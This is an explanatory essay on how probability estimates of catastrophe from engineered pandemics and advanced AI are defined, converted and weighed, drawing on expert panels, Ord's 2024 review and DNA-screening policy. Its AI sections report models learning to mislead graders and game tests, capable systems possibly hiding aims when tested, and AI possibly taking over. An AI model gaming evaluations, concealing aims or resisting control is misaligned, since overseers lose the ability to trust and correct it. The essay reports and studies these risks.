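# How opposing factors are weighed in estimates of catastrophic risk from engineered pandemics and advanced AI

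## What a catastrophic risk estimate says

A catastrophic risk estimate is the probability that a disaster of a stated size happens within a stated period. Researchers, forecasters and AI developers have published many such estimates for engineered pandemics and advanced AI. An engineered pandemic is the spread of a pathogen that people have made or altered. Advanced AI could cause mass deaths because someone misuses it, because it fails, or because it escapes human control. Some developments, such as AI systems that help novices with difficult laboratory work, raise these probabilities, and others, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA, lower them. Weighing these effects against each other requires numbers that measure the same thing, but the published numbers often measure different things.

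Two estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, both from 2026, differ by a factor of more than 33. The median member of a standing panel of AI experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A few months later, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, had written that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at "&gt;10% within the next decade".

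Part of the gap comes from the dates, since Hubinger's decade runs to 2036 and the expert figure stops in 2030. But the same experts gave a median of 2% by 2050, so their median for 2036 can't consistently be above 2%, which still leaves at least a factor of five between the estimates. The difference in severity makes the disagreement larger. The Institute counts a catastrophe once 10% of humanity dies, whereas Hubinger wrote about everyone dying. A forecaster can't coherently think extinction is more likely than the death of at least 10% of humanity, because extinction would include it.

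If Hubinger expects faster AI progress than the experts do, that explains only part of the gap between their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts also answered on the assumption that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Their median rose to 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, which is at most half of Hubinger's figure even though it covers a milder event and a longer period.

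Most of this gap is therefore disagreement, though it is between one person, Hubinger, and the panel's median. A fair number of panel members could agree with Hubinger without moving that median, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute roughly half the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts. Disagreement this large also persists when everyone answers the same question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

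### The event and its threshold

People in the field often call their personal estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The term has no fixed definition, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses "doom" to cover several kinds of disaster. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute, linking to an Axios report, describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction. His quoted words don't specify extinction, so a reader who sees only the Institute's description will think he is more pessimistic than those words show.

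A usable estimate of catastrophic risk needs a threshold, the level of harm at which an event counts as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. For AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) define the threshold in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with examples such as 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

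Forecasters have to agree on what counts as extinction. A 2022 forecasting tournament defined it as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, as Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* "Existential catastrophe" is a wider term that covers both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for example through a collapse or a dystopia from which people never recover.

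Permanent disempowerment means that people lose control of their future for good, which could happen without anyone dying. In a statement quoted by Axios, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, said he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence without better alignment, and described only as a possible result that "most people could die".

| Threshold | What has to happen | Published figure | Source |
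|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | A human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people | 0.3% a year, for 2028 (median expert) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 1 million deaths | AI causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | At least 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk (expert means) | Saeri and colleagues |
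| 10% of humanity | More than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, with AI as the cause | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 (median expert) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Extinction | An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100, 1% (biorisk experts) or 0.01% (superforecasters) | Williams |
| Permanent disempowerment | People lose control of their future, whether or not they die | A separate question from the one on deaths | Forecasting Research Institute |

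How much the threshold matters depends on who is answering. For an engineered pathogen that kills 10% of humanity, the medians that Williams gives are 3% among biorisk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Moving the threshold to extinction divides the experts' figure by three and the superforecasters' figure by about 80. The two groups are less than a factor of four apart on whether such a catastrophe happens, and much further apart on whether anyone survives it. (Only seven biorisk experts completed that final survey, so their medians are fragile.)

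Several thresholds also accept economic damage in place of deaths. Saeri and colleagues list $100 billion in damage beside 1 million deaths, and warn that their anchors may not be equivalent. The Forecasting Research Institute pairs $220 billion with 100,000 deaths on its dashboard of forecasts by AI models, and $100 billion with 50 deaths in a question to its expert panel. A financial disaster that kills nobody could meet any of these thresholds. This is probably partly why one survey finds a 10% chance of "catastrophe" in 18 separate areas by 2030 while another finds 0.3% overall.

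### Which causes count

Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, and the epidemic kills a tenth of humanity. A forecaster could count that as a catastrophe from engineered pandemics, AI, or both. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its AI models about catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", meaning the nearest cause in the chain, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot qualifies. In Saeri and colleagues' scheme of 24 risks, an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs to two of them, so adding up all 24 probabilities would count it twice.

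The same ambiguity affects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" over the next century. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five problems the phrase might cover, including an AI that obeys a malicious operator, and finds no clear statement of which ones Ord meant.

Two people could agree on everything that might happen and still assign different shares of the total risk to AI, because they count AI's involvement differently. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Panel members who assigned AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to disaster. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their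 own right.

Hubinger's post doesn't specify how the harm would occur, so an AI-assisted pandemic would presumably count towards the 10%. That can't close the gap with the experts, because their median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, including AI, was 4.2% by 2050.

### What the forecaster assumes people will do

A frightening epidemic forecast may turn out wrong because it leads people to stay at home. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* distinguishes forecasts, which predict what will happen, from projections, which describe what would happen under different human choices. Published risk figures include both kinds, and their labels rarely make clear which kind they are.

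The 2022 tournament collected forecasts, in which participants gave their overall view. Williams counts this as a limitation because each participant had to guess privately which policies governments would adopt. Saeri and colleagues instead collected projections, which assumed a particular policy scenario. Under business as usual, with no new measures aimed specifically at AI, their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%.

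A forecaster can think a technology is very dangerous and still give a low estimate because they expect people to act. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that AI would kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first. Hubinger's 10% figure may instead assume inadequate safeguards. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presents it as the danger "without proper safeguards", which would make it a projection and hard to compare with the experts' 0.3%. However, the sentence Hubinger posted doesn't include that condition.

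### From one year to many

The 0.3% figure for AI covers roughly four and a half years, from the survey in mid-2026 to the end of 2030, while the 0.3% figure for human-caused epidemics covers only 2028. Williams reports that tournament teams who counted past pandemics that killed more than 1% of humanity within five years most often arrived at a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year.

Converting an annual probability into a cumulative one takes a short formula. If the chance of the event in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains:

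1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the epidemic figure, *p* is 0.003, and over ten years the formula gives 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3%. Multiplying 0.3% by ten gives almost the same answer, but multiplication overstates the probability over longer periods. From 2022 to 2100, a rate of 0.3% a year comes to about 21% by the formula and 23% by multiplication. At 0.35% a year, the formula gives 24%. The tournament teams used the formula to convert their historical rate into a chance of roughly 20–24% by 2100.

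The formula assumes that the rate stays constant. That is a strong assumption here because the experts who gave 0.3% were answering only about 2028, in a study of how AI might change that rate. The 3% figure for the decade is a conversion of their number, not a forecast anyone made.

Converting estimates with different deadlines to yearly rates puts them on one scale. The AI experts' 0.3% by 2030 works out at about 0.07% a year. A constant rate at that level would produce 1.6% by 2050 and 4.9% by 2100, close to the panel's actual medians of 2% and 5%. The experts' answers therefore look like a roughly steady yearly risk, which is a little surprising for a technology changing so fast. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the AI models' estimates for the same three dates were 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. Those work out at about 0.1% a year until 2030, nearly 0.3% a year from 2030 to 2050,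 and about half that from 2050 to 2100.

Hubinger's 10% in a decade is just over 1% a year, around 15 times the experts' rate. This rough conversion about halves the original 33-fold gap, because the two estimates cover different periods.

### Expected deaths and degrees of belief

Two equally likely events can have very different death tolls. Expected deaths account for this by multiplying an event's probability by its average toll. A 0.3% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, amounts to at least 2.4 million expected deaths, compared with 300 for a 0.3% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000.

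GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives its results as both a yearly probability and expected deaths. In one scenario, AI makes many more science graduates capable of a biological attack, and the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years. About 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic, and dividing the additional deaths by the increase in probability gives an average toll of around 1.4 million when one did occur.

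These probabilities also differ in kind from an insurer's. The historical rate for large natural pandemics is a frequency, the number of events divided by the number of years, though the forecasters disagreed about which years to use. For engineered attacks, there is almost nothing to count. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where experts can consult decades of incident records, with sophisticated modern biological attacks, whose base rate is "effectively zero". Experts must reason about attacks that have never taken place, so the percentage they give is a degree of belief. Saeri and colleagues describe their own results as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

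A belief can still be more or less accurate, provided that it can be checked. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes the remedy of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which is to tie the prediction to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is of limited use when the prediction is that all humans will die. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside AI companies for enormous uncertainty. If so, it carries less information than an actuary's 10%, and the difference between one person's 10% and another's 15% means little. Predictions of smaller disasters are easier to check because people would be alive to see whether they came true. For example, the Forecasting Research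 Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050.

### When large forces nearly cancel

Four more terms describe how a development changes a risk estimate. The baseline risk is the probability of the catastrophe without that development. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. A mitigation is a measure meant to lower the probability or the harm of a catastrophe. The net effect is the change in overall risk after counting harmful and protective effects.

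Uplift is the increase in a person's abilities from using an AI system. A system could provide a lot of uplift and still barely affect the chance of an epidemic if hardly anyone wants to start one, or if suppliers refuse the orders of those who do.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, the experts' median baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They then kept that assumption and added two mitigations: AI companies stop users from tricking models into ignoring their restrictions, and the law requires sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The median fell to 0.4%. If these annual risks stayed constant, the risks over ten years would be about 3%, 12% and 4%.

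The net effect is a rise in annual risk of 0.1 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.4%. It combines a harmful change of 0.95 points with a protective one of 0.85. The experts' answers imply that AI and the safeguards both matter a lot to this risk, although the totals alone don't show it. If the safeguards failed while the AI capability remained, the risk would roughly triple. An error of about a tenth in the estimate of either change would be as large as the entire net effect.

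## Developments that raise or lower the two risks

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. In February 2024, Ord revisited these estimates in a lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, asking what had changed since he wrote the book. The lecture is a clear example of how an assessor builds a list of opposing factors. Ord includes only changes that bear on existential catastrophe, explains how each could affect the chance of one, and judges whether it raises or lowers the risk. He then gives an overall direction for each risk.

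*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each of his original figures "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That gives a range of 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 for AI. The post describes even this range as surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. *Critical Review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's total of one in six for all causes, more than half of which comes from AI.

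### What changed between 2020 and 2024

Most of the changes Ord listed for pandemics came from Covid, and some lowered the risk while others raised it. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record for a new vaccine was ten years. But countries cooperated for only a few months before the response split along political lines. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did worse than Ord had expected, and the British and American governments spent little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. Research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous continued much as before.

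Ord also welcomed better ways of detecting new pathogens and cleaning indoor air, but worried that language models would help people with bad intentions learn to engineer a pathogen. He called the overall picture for pandemics "mixed", with no clear direction.

For AI, Ord picked out three changes. The first was that the leading systems went from game-playing agents in 2019, which learned by trial and error to beat an opponent, to language models by 2024, which learn by predicting human writing. Ord thought this shift had mixed effects. Language models weren't inherently agents, they absorbed a great deal about human values, and their abilities might level off near those of the people whose writing they learned from. But they improved very quickly and needed so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories came to depend on large technology companies. The second change, a race between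 those companies, was bad in his view, and the third, new interest from governments, was good. He called the overall picture for AI mixed as well.

Ord revised neither number. He explained that he had rounded the 2020 figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. If the available values are 1 in 10, 1 in 30 and 1 in 100, for example, a risk of 1 in 30 has to rise to roughly 1 in 17 before it rounds to 1 in 10. A 50% increase would leave the published figure unchanged. Ord therefore kept the numbers because he thought the net change was too small to alter the rounded figures, which doesn't mean that the good and bad changes cancelled out.

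The lecture also separates changes in the world from changes in what people know about it. In Ord's clearest example, climate change, action on emissions lowered the risk, whereas better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon showed that the risk had always been lower than people had thought. The same distinction applies to pandemics. Health agencies were probably about as weak in 2018 as in 2020, so Covid mostly revealed a danger that already existed. An assessor who learns of this weakness should raise the estimate, but has no reason to expect the danger to keep growing.

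It can be hard to tell what an old estimate already included. Ord expected language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities, but he didn't see this as a new kind of risk, because biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. His estimate of 1 in 30 presumably allowed for some of that spread, so adding the full effect of AI would count part of it twice.

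### What makes an engineered pandemic more likely

Biotechnology has kept getting cheaper and more accessible since the lecture. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) describe falling costs and a synthetic DNA market worth $5.95 billion in 2026 and projected to reach $24 billion by 2034. The demand comes from research, medicine and agriculture.

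Ord argues in his lecture that the trend matters anyway. Hardly anyone wants to cause a catastrophe, but the more people who could cause one, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. As long as that chance is small, doubling the number of capable people roughly doubles it, provided that the newcomers are as likely to be malicious as the people who already had the ability. There have been too few attackers to test this assumption.

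AI could enlarge this group faster by supplying knowledge that used to take years of training. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. Later that month US senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office, quoting a letter in which executives at the same four companies saw a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". This is the executives' judgement, but they have access to their companies' own test results.

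AI models can outperform experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, according to *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), written for BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people and funds projects in the field. But a good score on such a test doesn't show that a novice with the same model could do the work. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues that physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She lists as an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is practical skill, equipment and time. Researchers have begun to study this question in laboratory trials.

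Oversight has lagged behind both trends, at least in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the country's biosecurity tools haven't kept pace with the technology or the threats. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic DNA worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders that are screened is probably much higher, because Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

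International oversight of biological weapons is weak. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them, has no enforcement mechanism. According to Scharfman and Strahle, its support unit has four staff and a budget of $2.2 million a year, less than the revenue of an average American McDonald's. These figures measure the effort put into oversight, but how much a larger unit would lower the chance of an attack is a matter of judgement.

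### Defences against an engineered pandemic

Ord listed what had changed, which is a natural way to update an old estimate. Defences can also be listed in the order of an attack's stages. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sorts US defences into prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), response and resilience. Giving each stage its own heading makes it easier to notice where little has improved.

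There has been a lot of recent rule-making on prevention, most of it about screening synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. Screening takes place just before a digital design is turned into physical material, so it can stop someone who has already had help from AI.

The White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026, about 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check orders and customers with tools that a government agency has verified, and must report suspicious orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal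 funding for up to five years. The policy replaces a weaker one from 2024, whose standing had been in doubt since President Trump withdrew the executive order behind it.

| Place | Measure | Who it covers | Latest status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
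| United States | Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | S. 3741 would extend screening to the private sector | Pending in Congress | Nuclear Threat Initiative; Mehta and Hopkins |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 | Mehta and Hopkins |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Suppliers and customers who choose to follow it | Published, voluntary | Mehta and Hopkins |
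| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private sector as well as public | Stalled over unrelated provisions | Mehta and Hopkins |

None of the compulsory measures is fully in force. When the Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated how much safeguards would lower the risk of an epidemic, they assumed that sellers would be legally required to screen. The United States doesn't yet have that requirement for the whole market. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place without federal funding. The November policy doesn't cover that research. An assessor who counts screening as a completed defence would therefore overestimate how much it lowers the risk.

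American rules could still have a wide effect if Congress extends them. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think this could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The market share is estimated from sales, but the predicted reduction in risk is a judgement about how suppliers and attackers would behave.

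AI developers' safeguards include refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who make them. Anthropic has published five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could contribute to biological weapons. According to Portside, the company banned the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen the safeguards in newer models. The company's monitoring therefore catches some misuse, but the fraction is unknown because nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed.

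Faster vaccines reduce the harm from an attack but do nothing to prevent one. Other measures, such as distancing, only have to hold until a vaccine arrives, and Ord argues that a shorter wait makes the whole task easier. The fall in development time from ten years to one was measured for a single disease and took an enormous effort, so it doesn't guarantee the same speed next time. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind some of the fastest Covid vaccines. AI, by contrast, may help. The World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) reports that AI is speeding up vaccine design, but presents faster treatments as a prospect.

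Early detection also gives people more time to respond. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and compares it with databases of known organisms. Ord was excited about it because it could reveal a new pathogen before doctors notice an unusual illness. The World Economic Forum reports that AI has since cut some of the analysis from weeks to hours, but warns that surveillance systems as a whole are struggling to keep pace. Quick analysis helps only if someone is already collecting samples in the right place. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote a chapter to how the United States could build and pay for a monitoring system, which suggests that much of it doesn't exist yet.

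Clean air would limit the spread of a pathogen that nobody has detected. Ord noticed how little Covid spread on aeroplanes, even to people sitting near an infected passenger, and attributed much of this to the planes' air filtration. He hoped that offices and schools would install similar filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lights. Such systems work against many pathogens, including new ones, require little effort from the public, and help with ordinary colds and flu. Research on them also doesn't help attackers, which is unusual in this field. Protective equipment such as respirators shares most of these advantages, but people have to own it and wear it. The evidence that filtration and respirators block infection is much better than the evidence about how many people would have them in a crisis.

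If governments can trace an engineered pathogen to its source, a state or group that fears retaliation has a reason not to release it. The World Economic Forum's article calls such attribution a critical element of deterrence. That is a judgement about motives, and attribution probably does least to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

### What has changed for advanced AI

Part of Ord's list is out of date because of developments since 2024. Developers have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also train these models partly by trial and error, as researchers did with the game-playing systems Ord had in mind in 2020. A model trained this way can learn methods that no human wrote down, so human writing no longer limits models' abilities in the way Ord thought it might. The shift to language models therefore looks less reassuring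 now than it did in 2024, when it looked mixed.

One danger of trial-and-error training is that it can teach a model to mislead its grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. The grader scores each attempt, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Researchers can measure how often a model games its tests, but whether the habit would lead a far more capable model to resist human control is a judgement, because no such model has been available to study.

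Faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving less time to find and fix problems. Paul Christiano, who helped create a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports his suggestion that AI may try to take over within three years. The trend in capabilities can be measured by comparing the test scores of successive models. Christiano thinks this trend resembles what people would see shortly before a disaster, but that is a judgement, and there is no earlier disaster to compare it with.

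AI systems that do AI research could shorten the time further. Each improvement would help produce the next, and human researchers would have less chance to check the work. Companies can record how many research tasks their systems finish and how quickly. Those records are of little use for estimating the chance of catastrophe, partly because the same systems can also do safety research. The effect on risk depends on whether safety research speeds up more than research that makes AI more capable.

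Competition affects nearly everything else on the list. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to cut corners on safety and release a system early. Ord's main example was Microsoft, which released a badly behaved chatbot in 2023 while trying to take search business from Google. Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and speeding up. Ord worried that the race would make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its systems became too dangerous. The concern has spread inside the companies. Gibbs mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that the race poses an existential threat. Resignations and rushed products are evidence of competitive pressure, but they don't show how much that pressure affects the risk.

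Several attempts to make AI safer weigh against these developments. The technical ones include alignment research and interpretability research, which examines a system's internal workings and could reveal a dangerous aim that its behaviour hides. Researchers can test both on existing models and measure the results, but those results may not hold for a more capable system, which may recognise that it is being tested or hide its aims better.

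Ord saw one benefit in the shift from game-playing systems to language models, and it still holds. Game-playing systems had no information about human values, whereas he thought a language model had probably been trained on more academic ethics than he had read. The remaining problem, as he put it, is making such models care.

Some mathematicians want to put AI safety work on a firmer footing. Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety just after he received a Fields Medal, and in September 2026 he announced an institute for this purpose. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers uses the 0.1 figure to illustrate why a small improvement would be worth having,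 not as an estimate. Tsimerman thinks that something like an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good, especially in the short term.

Outside assessors reduce the risk by finding problems that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for "embedded evaluators" at all the leading AI companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November. Both companies kept some control over what the assessors publish. So far, anyone can verify that the assessors have access, but the arrangements are only weeks old and it is too early to say whether their findings will change a decision.

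Government action was the only item on Ord's AI list that he counted as plainly good, and its record since then is mixed. He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump has withdrawn, and the new British AI Safety Institute, which the government has renamed the AI Security Institute. Mehta and Hopkins mention that Britain also refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Elsewhere, lawmakers have gone further since Ord spoke, and the European Union and California now have laws that require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks. It is hard to say whether governments offer more protection now than in 2024. Laws also lower risk only if companies comply in ways that change what they build.

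Voluntary restraint would slow AI development. Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and asked for common safety standards among democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian ones where possible. Ferguson, a historian, is sceptical and treats the sudden agreement among AI leaders as a bad sign. Christiano has argued that the world needs the ability to slow or stop AI development, and he doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A promise to slow down is weak evidence that a company will do so, and a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up. The effect of voluntary restraint therefore depends heavily on the competition described above.

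### Developments that act in both directions

Some developments can both raise and lower risk for the same reason. AI that helps people understand viruses, for example, can help an attacker or a vaccine developer. According to Portside's article, AI lowers the barriers to dangerous knowledge, but it could also help scientists work out the make-up of a new virus and mass-produce a treatment sooner. Listing "AI for biology" only as a factor that raises risk, or only as one that lowers it, would hide most of what matters.

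The disagreement is about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Scharfman and Strahle think it helps attackers significantly faster, because laboratory advice and design tools may improve as quickly as computing does, while physical defences such as stockpiles and filtration have to be built. But Jetelina's point about laboratory work also applies to attackers, since they can't finish their task on a computer. If physical work slows both sides, the comparison depends on how much of it each has to do. This favours attackers, who may need only one laboratory while defenders need to protect whole populations, though perhaps not for long if governments build general defences in advance. No published measurement settles the question, because vaccine speeds and test scores for AI models have no common unit.

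Openly released models pose a similar problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The developer can't watch how people use it or close a dangerous user's account the way Anthropic did in its five cases. A release is also permanent, so safeguards the developer invents later won't protect copies already in use.

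Releasing a model openly lets many more people study and use it. Independent researchers can look for faults and test interpretability methods without asking a company's permission, and health agencies in poorer countries can use the model for defence at low cost. Open release may also stop a few companies from gaining too much power. The danger of engineered pandemics grows with the model's biological knowledge, so open release could lower the overall risk if the model is weak but raise it if the model is strong. The effect on the risk of losing control of AI is even less clear, because openness helps safety researchers but also lets more developers join the race to build advanced AI.

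Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that small disasters could make large ones less likely by frightening people into action. A small disaster can also do lasting damage to the trust and institutions a country would need in a larger one.

The size of a disaster doesn't seem to be a good guide to the size of the response. Biosecurity specialists had expected governments to react to a pandemic by panicking, spending heavily for a while and then losing interest. When Covid came, Ord saw hardly any panic stage, with disappointing spending in Britain and worse in the United States. By contrast, what he called an amazing shift in official attention to AI followed just a few months of public access to ChatGPT and its rivals, which had caused nothing close to Covid's death toll.

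Covid may have affected the rules more slowly, however. Mehta and Hopkins count three US federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. They attribute the increase partly to the pandemic, which put biosecurity on the political agenda, and partly to worries about AI and other evidence that screening had gaps. Their count includes letters, reports and bills that never became law, so it is a better measure of the attention screening received than of the protection it provides.

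## How experts, forecasters and AI models are asked for a probability

Ord weighed his list of developments alone. Researchers get a probability from a group through elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting people's estimates. They choose a panel, set the question, ask for private estimates, share the reasons behind them, let panelists revise their estimates, and report how far apart the final answers are.

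The standard way to ask experts for a probability is the Delphi method, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts read the same briefing, then each writes down a probability and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the agreements, the disagreements and the outliers' reasoning. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Saeri and colleagues used this method to ask 272 experts for estimates on 24 kinds of AI risk, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

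The first round is private because people who hear a confident colleague's number tend to move towards it, which leaves the panel with fewer independent opinions. Anonymity in later rounds makes it harder to defer to the most senior person. Even with both precautions, a panel can converge on a wrong answer, for example if its members have all read the same mistaken paper.

The method is also slow and can be expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months and that specialists may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. For a question about AI, the strongest available system may have changed by the time the last round ends.

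### Choosing the panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 0.3% and 2% figures for an AI-caused catastrophe, is meant to be broad. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys through 2028. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. At the launch, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The Institute looked for experts with standing in their fields. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and about a quarter of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Members explain their forecasts in writing.

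A survey in February 2026 polled attendees before a summit for leading people in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median expert on LEAP's very different panel gave 10% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and 5% for one caused by AI.

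Some of that difference comes from the questions asked. LEAP asks about the death of a tenth of humanity, which leaves out disempowerment without mass deaths. One attendee put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gives a closer comparison, because it asked about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median among 1,321 researchers was 5%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. That survey counted only AI, which would lower its answers relative to the summit's, but it set no deadline, which would raise them. The summit's median was still five times as high. AI progress in the more than two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap.

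I think of the rest as selection.

 

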